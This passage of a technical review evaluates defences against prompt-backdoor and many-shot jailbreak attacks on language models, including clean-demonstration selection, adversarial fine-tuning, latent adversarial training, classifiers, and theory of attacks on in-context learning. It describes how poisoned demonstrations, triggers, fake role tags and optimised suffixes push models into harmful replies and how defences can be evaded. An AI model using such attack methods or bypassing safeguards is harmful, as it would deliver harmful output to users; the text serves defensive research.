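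The proof doesn't guarantee the bound. It shows that the average of r over queries is at least R, but the attack can still succeed often when that average is high. If r is 1/9 for one query and 9 for another, the average is about 4.6, which would suggest a success rate of 18%. But the attack succeeds with probability 90% on the first query and 10% on the second, an average of 50%. The proof also treats queries with the trigger as if they were independent of the demonstrations, although the attacker inserts the trigger because it makes the backdoor concept more probable.

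Correctly labelled poisoned examples, as in the attack by Zhao and colleagues that Ren and colleagues used for their classification tests, pose a further problem for the formula. Under the simplifying assumption, both concepts predict those labels equally well, so a would be 1 and adding such examples should not strengthen the attack. The formula is more useful for choosing clean examples than for estimating the most an attacker can achieve.

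### How ICLShield chooses its examples

For a clean example, b is large if the task concept makes the correct answer very probable or the backdoor concept makes it improbable. ICLShield selects k examples from a trusted, labelled dataset, half of each kind.

ICLShield looks for examples whose correct answer is highly probable under the task concept. It estimates this by ranking the dataset by P(yᵢ | xᵢ, S), the probability the model assigns to the correct label when the poisoned demonstrations are in the prompt. This estimate works because a concealed backdoor leaves the model's answers to ordinary inputs accurate.

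The ideal examples for ICLShield would resemble the trigger but have the correct label, so that the backdoor would get them wrong. One such example would be a clean review phrased much like the trigger but correctly labelled "positive". Because the defender doesn't know the trigger, ICLShield ranks examples by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the embedding of the whole poisoned set, on the assumption that the poisoned set carries some of the trigger's meaning.

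Ren and colleagues tested this on 11 open models and two commercial ones. On the open models, ICLShield lowered attack success by an average of 29.14 percentage points, compared with 3.47 for ONION and 3.06 for back-translation. The table gives some of their classification results, in per cent. The last column shows accuracy on queries without the trigger, before and after ICLShield.

| Model and task | No defence | ONION | Back-translation | ICLShield | Ordinary accuracy |
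|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B, film reviews | 92.19 | 98.13 | 82.30 | 35.97 | 78.25 → 77.32 |
| Llama 3 8B, film reviews | 47.63 | 60.07 | 41.80 | 17.16 | 94.73 → 94.40 |
| OPT-66B, film reviews | 100.00 | 97.91 | 95.93 | 76.35 | 87.64 → 68.59 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B, news topics | 97.03 | 61.22 | 55.27 | 9.33 | 69.30 → 53.80 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B, news topics | 20.37 | 24.18 | 14.32 | 9.29 | 69.10 → 51.90 |
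| GPT-4o, news topics | 11.78 | 10.27 | 10.08 | 2.34 | 89.52 → 88.89 |

ICLShield had the lowest attack success in every row, but it sometimes greatly reduced accuracy on ordinary queries. With GPT-NeoX 20B on news topics, it reduced errors on triggered queries by about 11 points but increased errors on ordinary queries by 17 points. An operator in that position would be better off with no defence unless the trigger appeared very often. With ICLShield, OPT-66B, the largest open model tested, lost 19 points of accuracy on ordinary queries, and the attack still succeeded on three quarters of triggered ones.

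ICLShield also weakened the attack that adds a step to maths solutions, which back-translation had failed to weaken. The attack's success rate fell from 86.28% to 14.86% on Llama 2 7B, but only from 98.33% to 64.29% on Llama 3 8B.

The team couldn't get the probabilities and embeddings needed for selection from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so they chose examples with open models and used them in prompts for the GPT models. Attack success on GPT-4o fell with almost no loss of accuracy, though the attacks were already weak against that model.

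Most of the benefit seems to come from adding clean examples rather than from how they are chosen. On GPT-Neo 1.3B with film reviews, attack success was 92.19% without a defence, 43.89% with examples chosen by similarity alone, 38.50% by confidence alone and 35.97% by both. Random examples did 9.20 points worse than the combination, which implies attack success of about 45%. An operator without access to embeddings could therefore get much of the protection by choosing examples at random. The gains slowed after six examples.

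Neither attack in these tests was designed to defeat ICLShield. An adaptive attacker could influence the selection procedure, because both rankings depend on the poisoned demonstrations. For example, the attacker might write demonstrations that draw the similarity search towards examples far from the trigger.

### Backdoors planted in training

*Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations* uses clean examples against a different threat, in which the attacker has poisoned the training data and the trigger rule is in the model's weights. The query may contain the trigger, but the prompt contains no bad examples. The clean examples therefore compete with what the model learned in training, and the attacker can't respond by adding more demonstrations.

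The team poisoned 10% of the training data for Llama 2 7B, then put five clean examples per class in front of each query. They drew the examples at random, picked those most similar to the query, or drew them at random and added ChatGPT's explanation of each label. The table gives attack success rates on film reviews, in per cent.

| Trigger | No defence | Random examples | Similar examples | With explanations |
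|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 99.12 | 17.28 | 29.71 | 10.31 |
| Added sentence | 99.01 | 60.00 | 64.14 | 52.85 |
| Biblical style | 69.08 | 38.49 | 42.00 | 27.63 |
| Unusual sentence structure | 100.00 | 55.00 | 61.18 | 40.46 |

Examples with explanations helped against every trigger, but choosing similar examples was worse than choosing them at random. On a six-way question-sorting task, examples with explanations reduced the sentence-structure attack's success rate from 100% to 0.20%. On film reviews, back-translation worked better than explanations against that attack, reducing its success rate to 33.77%.

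Accuracy on clean film reviews barely changed, but it fell by roughly 6 to 8 points on the tasks with more classes. The cause seems to have been a mismatch between training and use, since these models had learned to classify questions one at a time and were now given 30 examples at once. With five examples per class, a model fine-tuned on data that included clean demonstrations reached 97.8% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for one fine-tuned without them. This fix requires training the model, which the intended user of this defence can't do.

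In a test by Ren and colleagues, random clean examples halved the success of a prompt backdoor attack on GPT-Neo 1.3B. This suggests that defensive demonstrations of this kind work moderately well against such backdoors, although Ren and colleagues write that they do not work well.

### Clean examples, spare room and the attacker's reply

Adding good examples uses up context and money. Two refusals cost almost nothing, but five examples for each of six classes add 30 examples to every query. Matching 205 harmful exchanges one for one would roughly double the length of the prompt, and an attacker with space left could then add another 200. An operator can add enough good examples to outweigh the bad ones when the operator fixes the number of untrusted examples, as in a shared set of eight film reviews. In a user's message, the attacker chooses the number, and the operator can only cap the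 message's length or rely on text that can work without being as long as the attack. The warning on Claude 2.0 is the only promising example of such text here.

Refusals are easy to obtain, since the operator can generate them with the model. Labelled examples must suit the task and come from a source that the attacker hasn't reached. *Defensive Demonstrations* includes a test on Llama 3 8B for operators who don't know the task in advance, using a mixed pool of examples from 28 other tasks. On film reviews, examples from this pool reduced the success of the rare-word trigger from 99.67% to 75.55%, and accuracy on clean reviews was only 71.70%. Random examples of the right task reduced the trigger's success to 57.35% and left accuracy at 96.87%.

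An operator who has a trusted pool for the right task could use it alone and discard the suspect demonstrations, which would remove the backdoor from the prompt. Ren and colleagues compare ways of choosing the clean examples but don't compare the mixture with clean examples alone. Keeping the suspect set makes sense if it contains information that the pool lacks, such as the film company's rule that any complaint makes a review "negative". But ordinary clean examples would include some mixed reviews labelled "positive", which would weaken the company's rule along with the attack.

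## Does fine-tuning on many-shot attacks stop them?

A developer with access to a model's weights can train the model on many-shot attacks so that it learns to answer safely however many harmful exchanges come first. The two main studies of this training had conflicting results. Anil and colleagues found that it only forces the attacker to write a longer prompt, while Ackerman and Panickssery found that it stopped nearly every attack they tried.

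### The training recipe

The developer starts with the kind of prompt an attacker would write, which has k exchanges in which an assistant misbehaves and then a new request. The developer adds a safe answer to the end. This is a refusal if the request is harmful, or a polite reply if the attacker is trying to make the model insult people. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = −log P(safe answer | x1, y1, ..., xk, yk, x_query)

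which is the NLL of the safe answer given the whole attack. The harmful replies y1 to yk are in the prompt but don't count towards the loss. If they did, the model would also be learning to write them.

A model trained only on attacks might learn to refuse whatever follows a long list of examples, even a film review, because every such list in its training ended in a refusal. The developer therefore mixes in ordinary conversations, and sometimes harmless tasks that the model can do only by learning from the examples.

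### Four experiments with Claude 2.0

Anil and colleagues first tested whether more of the usual post-training would stop the attacks. They measured the power law at several points during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good answers, and during reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a preference model scores them. Neither kind of training included many-shot attacks. In both cases the intercept rose, so the model became less likely to misbehave after a short prompt, but the slope didn't flatten.

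Reinforcement learning can also concentrate more of a model's probability on its most likely answers, which would raise the NLL of other answers without making the model safer. The team ran further tests to rule this out as the main reason for the higher intercept.

They then added attacks to both kinds of training. For supervised fine-tuning, they paired attacks of up to ten demonstrations with harmless answers, and also included harmless demonstrations followed by harmless answers. They tested the fine-tuned model on attacks of up to 30 demonstrations. For reinforcement learning, they started with a smaller Claude 2.0 model that had not yet been through that stage, and replaced the prompts normally used to teach harmlessness with attacks of up to ten demonstrations. When an attack worked, the preference model penalised the harmful reply.

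The intercept rose again, but the slope stayed about the same and the floor K didn't change significantly. The training therefore made neither of the changes that would stop an attacker with unlimited prompt length. Using attacks for as much as half of the reinforcement-learning prompts made no qualitative difference. Anil and colleagues say a different kind of fine-tuning might work better, but they expect it to be hard to find one without side effects.

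Supervised training on attacks also changed how the model responded to demonstrations of harmless answers. These initially made another harmless answer more probable, but after enough training they no longer did.

Anil and colleagues write that the model had learned the distribution of harmless answers during training. If so, it had nothing left to learn from the demonstrations, and the result need not mean that fine-tuning damaged in-context learning, which a defence ought to avoid. The result doesn't show whether the model could still learn something unfamiliar from its prompt, such as the film company's rule that any complaint makes a review "negative".

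After reinforcement learning, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the harmless test answers went up instead. The team thought this was probably because the model had developed its own way of answering, which differed from the fixed answers in the test.

### A better result on Llama 3.1

Ackerman and Panickssery, the latter of whom also worked on the earlier study, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples, using each one once. The attacks contained either 8 to 49 demonstrations of answers to harmful questions or 8 to 65 of insults. Half of the attacks used the model's real role tags. The other half put the whole conversation inside the user's message, with invented tags that sometimes changed between exchanges.

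The other examples were everyday and scientific conversations, plus a few number-sequence puzzles. Each puzzle came with worked examples in the user's message, so training on the puzzles still encouraged the model to learn from demonstrations.

The table gives the percentage of replies that two judges considered appropriate after the longest attacks, with a range where the judges differed. The same two judges assessed the replies in the role-tag tests.

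| Question set | Used in training | Demonstrations | Real tags, before | Real tags, after | Invented tags, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | yes | 48 | 54–56 | 98 | 97–98 |
| Harmful 2 | no | 48 | 71 | 99 | 100 |
| Harmful 3 | no | 28 | 78–79 | 96 | 99–100 |
| Insults | yes | 48 | 3–4 | 97–100 | 98–99 |

The improvement on insults is the most impressive, because removing the real tags had left most replies inappropriate. On harmful questions with invented tags, 99% to 100% of the model's replies were already appropriate before training, so there was little to gain. The results on Harmful 2 and 3 suggest that the model learned more than how to handle its two training sets, though Harmful 2 and 3 are still sets of harmful questions.

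The slopes also improved. The next table gives each slope as the change in the logarithm of the average NLL per token when the number of demonstrations doubles. A negative slope means longer attacks are more effective.

| Question set | Before, invented tags | After, real tags | After, invented tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful 2 | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.003 |
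| Harmful 3 | −0.007 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| Insults | −0.013 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

After training, extra demonstrations no longer helped the attacker on three sets. They still helped on the remaining set, Harmful 1, even though it was one of the training sets.

Ackerman and Panickssery also tried including the fake assistant's replies in the loss, hoping this would help the model distinguish real tags from fake ones. This flattened the slopes remarkably well, and the model's replies still looked good, but they abandoned the method because it might have been teaching the model to misbehave.

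Another attempt added vectors to the model's internal activations instead of changing its training data. The vectors were meant to mark text as coming from the user or the assistant, so that the model would stop treating the attacker's text as its own. Every version either had too little effect or disrupted ordinary learning from the prompt along with the attack. This would be expected if the attack and ordinary learning share a mechanism, although a clumsy change to the activations could also damage both even if they don't.

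### How long would the attack have to be?

The slope on Harmful 1 stayed negative, so a long enough prompt should work. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the model starts to comply when the average NLL per token falls to about 1.0. They project that the trained model would reach that point at around 256 demonstrations, or about 32,000 tokens.

This is a very rough estimate. The fitted line for real tags has an intercept of 0.10 and a slope of −0.011, which would put the crossing nearer to 550 demonstrations, and the margin of error on the slope alone allows a range of about 200 to 2,200. The threshold is also uncertain, because with invented tags the untrained model was already slightly below 1.0 at 48 demonstrations, yet 99% of its replies were still appropriate.

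A direct test would be better than a projection, and a prompt with 256 demonstrations should fit easily in the model's context window. Ackerman and Panickssery kept their prompts within 8,192 tokens, which they give as the size of that window, but Meta released Llama 3.1 with a window of 128,000 tokens.

They acknowledge that the flat slopes might turn downwards in longer prompts, but point out that Anil and colleagues saw no change of slope as the number of demonstrations rose into the hundreds. However, those measurements came from models without this training, so they can't show whether a model trained on attacks of up to 65 demonstrations will resist one of 300.

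### What did the training cost?

A model that refuses everything would pass all of these tests, so the team also measured how often the model refused 200 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones that look dangerous, from a collection called OR-Bench. After training, the model refused significantly fewer of the harmless prompts. It also refused slightly more of the harmful ones, but that difference could be due to chance.

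To test in-context learning, the researchers showed the model up to 64 examples, each pairing a string of sixteen ones and zeros with sixteen labels of "even" or "odd". The prompt contained no instructions, so the model had to work out the task from the examples. It did so about as well after training as before.

This is reassuring, but the puzzle resembles the number sequences in the training data, which were included to protect this ability. A harder test would use film reviews with the company's unusual labels, since the model would have to follow examples that contradict the labels it would otherwise give, without also following harmful examples.

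After fine-tuning, the model's average score on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions that GPT-4 marks out of ten, fell from 7.85 to 7.73, well within the margin of error. The judges also compared the two versions' replies side by side at the end of long, ordinary conversations. They preferred the original model's reply 52% to 59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18% to 23%.

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to style, since the trained model explained less and used fewer lists. They expect a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations would fix the problem. The judges preferred the trained model's refusals, which were more specific and more helpful in tone.

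When the judges assessed each reply separately, their ratings of the trained and untrained models showed no statistically significant difference. On conversations from ChatBot Arena, which collects people's chats with language models, GPT-4 rated 78% of the untrained model's replies appropriate and 69% of the trained model's. The margin of error allows for a decline of up to 21 points, so a developer would want a larger test before deploying the trained model.

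### Why do the two studies disagree?

| | Anil and colleagues | Ackerman and Panickssery |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 2.0 family | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Longest attack in training | 10 demonstrations | 49 (harmful questions), 65 (insults) |
| Longest attack in the test | 30 (supervised training) | 48, or 28 on Harmful 3 |
| Format of attacks in training | standard dialogue | half real tags, half invented |
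| Measure | NLL of a harmful response | average NLL per token, and judges' ratings of replies |
| Slope after training | about the same | flatter on one set, flat or rising on three |

Ackerman and Panickssery believe that the model doesn't generalise beyond its training set unless the training data includes the invented tags. They don't report an experiment that removes only those tags.

Their explanation makes sense for attacks in unfamiliar formats, but Anil and colleagues saw the slope persist in standard attacks. It could explain that result only if training with invented tags also helped against real ones. One guess, which would be fairly easy to test, is that this training forces the model to recognise a planted conversation from its content because it can't rely on any particular tag.

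Prompt length is an equally plausible explanation. After supervised training, Anil and colleagues tested prompts three times as long as those used in training, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery tested none longer than their longest training prompt. But if length were the only difference, the curves for Claude 2.0 should have flattened up to ten demonstrations and steepened afterwards. Anil and colleagues instead describe a single power law with much the same slope as before training.

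The models also differed in their prior training. Llama had already gone through Meta's full post-training, while Anil and colleagues ran their reinforcement learning on a model that had not completed post-training. A model that already refuses most harmful requests may need only a little more training to refuse them in long prompts too.

The choice between total and average NLL probably matters less. If every response has the same length, dividing by that length moves the curve down on a log-log plot without changing its slope. If the lengths differ, the total gives more weight to longer responses, which could change the slope somewhat.

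A bigger problem is that neither version of the NLL tracks behaviour closely. On Harmful 1 with 48 demonstrations and real tags, training raised the logarithm of the average NLL only from −0.11 to 0.03, yet the share of appropriate replies rose from about 55% to 98%. The reason may be that the first few words usually determine whether a model complies or refuses. The rest of a harmful answer is fairly predictable once it has begun, so hundreds of easily predicted tokens dominate the average.

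Anil and colleagues judged their trained models by the probability of harmful responses. Those models may have refused much more often than the curves suggest. If so, the two studies disagree about very long prompts but not necessarily about prompts with 30 demonstrations.

Neither study separates the effects of tag variety, training length, starting model and the other training data. An experimenter could do this by training several copies of one model and changing one factor at a time. For example, two copies could train on attacks of up to ten demonstrations, one with invented tags and one without, and two more on attacks of up to 50, split the same way. Testing all four with several hundred demonstrations, and recording both the NLL and the replies, would do much to separate the effects of tag variety and training length.

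For now, the Llama result is a good reason to include varied many-shot attacks in safety training, but only weak evidence that doing so protects against attacks of every length. Unlike removing role tags, fine-tuning still works when somebody else hosts the model. But Ackerman and Panickssery point out that anyone with an open model's weights can train the protection away.

### Attacking the activations instead of the prompt

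Training on example attacks depends on the developer's ability to think of them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes ordinary adversarial training as "not a silver bullet" and presents latent adversarial training as a more general method. In latent adversarial training, the adversary changes the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes the prompt) rather than the words of the prompt.

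Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a targeted version that aims at a particular harmful answer. Let h be the activations for a harmful request and δ a change to them. In simplified form, each round of training has two steps:

1. With the weights fixed, find the δ no larger than ε that minimises −log P(harmful answer | h + δ).
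2. With δ fixed, adjust the weights to reduce −log P(safe answer | h + δ).

The limit ε matters because a large enough change could make the model produce anything. The full method also trains the model to avoid the harmful answer, and trains it on harmless requests without δ so that it stays useful. In the main experiments, the team combined this with a similar attack on the token embeddings.

Each example in their training data paired one harmful request with a safe answer and a harmful one. They tested the result on six kinds of attack, including many-shot prompts combined with an optimised suffix. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Refusal training uses the same pairs of answers without any change to the activations.

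| Training | Many-shot with suffix | Rewriting by a second model | Attacker starts the reply | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 16.5 | 8.9 | 48.8 | 63.8 |
| Refusal training | 3.3 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 63.9 |
| Latent and embedding attacks added | 0.0 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 61.3 |

Plain refusal training had already removed four fifths of the successful many-shot attacks, and adding attacks on activations and embeddings during training eliminated the rest. A developer worried only about many-shot attacks would lose 2.6 points on MMLU and use nine times as much computation to remove the last 3.3 points of attack success. A better reason to use the method is that it also helped against the other attacks, including one that refusal training seems to have made slightly more effective. Compliance with harmless requests barely changed, at 99.8%.

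A success rate of zero doesn't imply a flat slope, since a longer attack might still work. The added suffix also may not make this a harder test than an ordinary many-shot attack. When Anil and colleagues added such a suffix to each demonstration, it helped the attacker a great deal in short prompts but much less in long ones. Sheshadri and colleagues also found other ways to get past the trained Llama 3 model by hand, though with some difficulty.

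The measured success rate also depends heavily on the grader. Against Llama 2 7B without adversarial training, the many-shot attack succeeded 20.8% of the time according to one automatic grader and 94.9% according to another. For Llama 3, the figures were 16.5% and 32.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues preferred the stricter grader, but estimate that in some cases most of the successes it counted were false positives.

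### Stronger models that reason for longer

All of the fine-tuned models described so far date from 2024 or earlier. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites preliminary evidence that many-shot attacks are more effective on larger models, and calls this particularly concerning. But larger models might also be better at learning when to ignore demonstrations, so the results on Llama could get better or worse with scale.

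*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) provides some evidence on more capable models, though not on fine-tuning. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues attacked OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which reason in writing before they answer. They let the models reason for longer, and did no adversarial training for these tests.

In the many-shot tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker filled that space with demonstrations of wrong answers, such as 42 every time or the correct answer plus one. Longer attacks worked better, but they usually failed more often when the model did more reasoning. In some cases a little reasoning helped the attacker at first, perhaps because the model needs some reasoning to follow the attacker's pattern.

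This doesn't depend on knowing the attack in advance, which is an advantage over fine-tuning. But the task in the test was unusually clear, because the instructions identified the text to ignore and each problem had one right answer. A chat service can't mark part of a user's message as hostile unless it already knows which part that is.

Results were less consistent for harmful requests, where even people disagree about what counts as a violation. An attacker using another language model often found wording that didn't clearly break the rules, and extra reasoning didn't prevent this. More reasoning probably helps a model apply a clear rule to a strange prompt, but it can't settle what a vague rule forbids.

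### Training a classifier after the first attack

A developer can also leave the chat model unchanged and train a separate classifier on variations of newly observed attacks, a method called Rapid Response. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works when the developer has seen only one example of each kind of attack. For each kind, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote about 1,000 variations on the example with different harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-Guard-2-8B, a small model that screens prompts before the chat model reads them, on these variations and ordinary user queries.

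The tests covered six kinds of attack, including many-shot prompts, on systems built around GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The average success rate fell by 99.6% on the kinds of attack the classifier had seen and by 93.6% on new variants. These are relative reductions, so an attack that originally succeeded half the time would succeed about 0.2% of the time in the first case and 3.2% in the second. The new variant of the many-shot attack had more demonstrations.

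The generated variations accounted for much of this. When the team trained the classifier on repeated copies of the original examples, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average over both tests. With the full set of variations, they succeeded about 1.3% of the time. Another defence, which used a language model to write text-matching rules, did well on familiar attacks but much worse on new variants.

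The averages don't show how well the classifier did against many-shot attacks in particular. Ordinary many-shot prompts never got past the original classifier, so the team strengthened the attack with text that misled the classifier about the demonstrations. Even then, the attack never worked on GPT-4o, and the team left that combination out, so the many-shot results come only from the two smaller chat models.

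Llama-Guard-2 can process only 8,192 tokens, so the system removed the middle of any prompt that didn't fit, and the classifier couldn't assess any demonstrations there. A typical many-shot attack has plenty more at the beginning and end, but an operator would be safer with a classifier whose context window is as long as the chat model's.

The fine-tuned classifier blocked only slightly more ordinary queries than before. This result may make the classifier look slightly better than it is, because the ordinary queries in training and testing came from the same collection, WildChat. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the benefit probably came from the classifier adapting to that collection.

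Unlike fine-tuning the chat model, using a classifier doesn't interfere with how the model learns from its prompt. The film-review application would work as before unless the classifier blocked one of its prompts by mistake. The classifier is also quicker to update when a new attack appears, although Huang and colleagues' work on poisoned training examples shows that an attacker can exploit the update process.

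Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the system works may be able to design attacks that evade it, which their benchmark didn't test. The developer also can't respond to an attack until someone notices it. The researchers therefore consider the approach better suited to misuse that requires many exchanges with the model than to cases where a single harmful answer could do serious damage.

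## How far does adversarial training protect against attacks it was not trained on?

A developer can't train a model on every possible attack, so the value of adversarial training depends on how well it also protects against longer or different attacks. This is hard to study in a large language model, which has already learned a great deal before its safety training begins. Theorists therefore study much smaller models that learn one simple task from examples, because they can sometimes prove what an attacker can achieve against them.

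### Learning linear regression from a prompt

The usual task is linear regression, which means predicting a number as a weighted sum of other numbers. Each demonstration pairs an input x, a list of d numbers, with a label y = w · x. The weights w stay the same throughout a prompt but change from one prompt to the next, and the prompt doesn't include them. The model has to use the demonstrations to predict w · x_query, the label of a new input x_query.

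The models are transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. The simplest has a single layer and linear attention, a simplified form of the operation by which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input. Training leads this model to perform one step of gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. With one number per input and a constant factor left out, its prediction from M demonstrations is

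prediction = x_query × (1/M) × sum over i of x_i y_i

Suppose a prompt has four demonstrations, each with x = 1 and y = 2. At x_query = 1, the model predicts 2. If an attacker changes one label to −10, the prediction becomes (2 + 2 + 2 − 10)/4 = −1. The attacker can get any other prediction by solving the same equation for the label.

*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) proved that, for inputs of any size, an attacker can make the single-layer model produce any chosen output by replacing a single demonstration. The attacker can use an ordinary input and choose the label, or use any label except zero and choose the input. The attack requires knowledge of the model's weights, the other demonstrations and the query. Further training on clean prompts doesn't help, because the theorem holds at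 every stage of training.

The model is vulnerable because it cannot discard an outlier. The median label in the example is still 2 after the attack, so a model that used the median would answer correctly.

The altered label has to be more extreme when the prompt contains more unaltered examples. Forcing the prediction to −1 takes a label of −10 with four examples, −118 with 40 and −1,198 with 400. A simple check on the range of the labels would catch the last two, but an attacker who can alter several examples can use less extreme labels. With 40 examples, ten labels of −10 have the same effect as one label of −118.

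### Training on altered examples

Anwar and colleagues also tested transformers built like OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2, but far smaller. Their main model had eight layers and about 6.4 million parameters. Each prompt had 40 demonstrations, with 20 numbers per input. The team had no exact formula for attacking these models, so they used gradient descent to adjust the chosen demonstrations until the prediction approached the attacker's target.

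Altering one input was usually enough, but attacks on labels generally had to alter several. The formula that works on the single-layer model made the larger models' predictions inaccurate but didn't move them to the target. The larger models had evidently learned something other than one step of gradient descent.

For adversarial training, the team altered either one or three examples in each prompt and trained the model to give the true answer anyway. They did this either from the start of training or as fine-tuning after ordinary training, using a fifth as many steps as the ordinary training had taken. Adversarial training from the start and adversarial fine-tuning worked about equally well.

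Adversarial training protected models against attacks that altered more examples than they had seen altered together in training. Models trained on three altered examples resisted attacks on seven, especially when the training altered inputs. Even training on one altered input improved resistance to attacks on seven or more. Training against one type of attack also protected against others, though less well.

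| Altered in training | Against altered inputs | Against altered labels | Against both together | Accuracy lost on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | modest gain | large gain | modest gain | moderate |
| Inputs | large gain | modest gain | large gain | very little |

The large gain against combined attacks in the last row is unsurprising, because 20 of the 21 numbers that such an attack changes in each example are part of the input.

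The attack used five steps of gradient descent in training and 100 in the tests, so the models also resisted a more thorough search than the one they had trained against. Both searches used the same method, though, and a different method might find attacks that this one missed.

Longer prompts helped when the attacker could alter a fixed number of examples, but made almost no difference when the attacker could alter a fixed share. The single-layer formula shows the same pattern, since ten altered labels out of 40 need the same value as one out of four. If an application draws examples at random from a store that is 10% poisoned, about 10% of each prompt will be poisoned however long it is, so lengthening the prompt would offer little protection.

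An attacker who can't access the victim model might tune the examples on another model. This worked well between models with three or six layers but poorly between larger ones, even when they differed only in their random starting weights. However, the test counted an attack as successful only if the model produced the number the attacker chose, and it is easier to cause just any wrong answer.

### Training on short attacks to stop long ones

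*Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) examines how long the attacks used in training need to be. In its version of the regression task, the attacker adds M altered demonstrations to a prompt of N honest ones. The labels stay correct, and the attacker can shift each input by a distance of at most ε. The attack succeeds if it causes any large error.

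The team worked out what a single-layer linear transformer learns from training on M_train altered examples, then bounded its error when an attacker uses M_test:

error ≤ O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² × M_test² / M_train⁴)

The O notation leaves out constant factors. The last term contains the fourth power of √M_test / M_train. If training uses 10 altered examples and the attacker uses 100, this ratio is 1. If the attacker uses 400, the ratio doubles to 2 and the last term becomes 16 times larger. Training on 20 altered examples brings the ratio back to 1. The developer therefore only has to double the length of the attacks used in training to keep the bound from growing when attacks become four times as long.

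This would be a large saving, but the model achieves it at a severe cost. In the simplest case, where the numbers in each input are independent with variance 1, the solution found by Fu and colleagues divides the model's predictions by

A = 1 + (d + 1)/(N + M_train) + ε² d M_train² / (N + M_train)²

The table shows the results of their formulas for a prompt with 100 honest demonstrations, 20 numbers per input and ε = √20, which is about the length of a typical input. Error is half the squared difference between the prediction and the right answer.

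| Altered examples in training | Average prediction on a clean prompt, as a share of the right answer | Upper bound on error when the attacker adds 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 2,802 |
| 5 | 47% | 951 |
| 10 | 22% | 240 |
| 20 | 8% | 67 |
| 40 | 3% | 44 |

The model becomes robust by ignoring its demonstrations. A model that always answered zero would have an average error of 10 under any attack, which is lower than every bound in the table. Fu and colleagues solved a simplified version of the training problem, so real training might shrink the predictions less. But a single-layer linear model has few other ways to become robust, because it can't single out the bad examples and can only raise or lower the influence of all of them. The GPT-2-style models must have learned a better method, which the theorem doesn't explain, since training on altered inputs reduced their accuracy very little.

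### Language models and longer suffixes

Fu and colleagues also trained five language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests followed by an optimised suffix of nonsense tokens. The suffixes were 5 to 50 tokens long in training and 5 to 120 in the tests.

When the same method produced the suffixes for training and testing, the attack success rate rose with √M_test / M_train, where M is the suffix length in tokens. The correlation was above 0.7 on all five models. Training on 20-token suffixes lowered the success rate by at least 30% in every experiment, including those with 120-token attack suffixes. This training took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

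These correlations only weakly support the square root. They would also appear if success depended on M_test / M_train, or on almost any other quantity that rises with the attack's length and falls with the length used in training. To test the square root, the team would have to compare how well different formulas fit the same results.

On most models, training nearly eliminated two attacks that produce suffixes in other ways. For two others, the correlation was significant on only some models. On Llama-3-8B, for instance, it was 0.26 for one and zero for the other.

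The team also tried two attacks that don't use suffixes, PAIR and DeepInception. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the harmful request. DeepInception uses a prompt written by people. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Model | No training | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Vicuna-7B | 84 | 53 | 48 | 42 | 55 |
| PAIR | Qwen2.5-7B | 71 | 20 | 17 | 25 | 26 |
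| DeepInception | Vicuna-7B | 76 | 39 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepInception | Qwen2.5-7B | 89 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training on suffixes gave considerable protection against both attacks, but lengthening the suffixes gave no further protection against PAIR. A developer worried about rewritten requests would do better to include some in training than to use longer suffixes.

None of these attacks contained demonstrations. The theory counts altered examples, while the experiments count tokens, and a single question and answer may be longer than 120 tokens. Fu and colleagues argue that a token in a prompt resembles an example, because each token acts as an input and the next one as its label. This is a reasonable way to motivate the theory, but the suffix results can't show that training on ten harmful exchanges would stop an attack with 100. When Anil and colleagues fine-tuned on many-shot attacks, longer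 prompts still helped the attacker.

### Training on altered embeddings

Searching for effective suffixes takes many hours, so some developers alter the token embeddings instead, as Sheshadri and colleagues did in part of their training. This method, called continuous adversarial training, uses gradient descent to adjust the embeddings directly, without searching through possible words. The altered embeddings usually don't correspond to any real text. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, tried to explain why the training still protects against attacks made of words.

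They added an embedding matrix to the single-layer linear transformer and let the attacker in training shift each embedded example by up to ε. In the test, the attacker shifts M of the N original inputs by up to ρ. Their bound is

error ≤ O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) × (sum over i of σ_i⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

The singular values σ_i measure how much the embedding matrix stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. The bound falls as ε grows, so training with larger shifts improves the guarantee against altered inputs.

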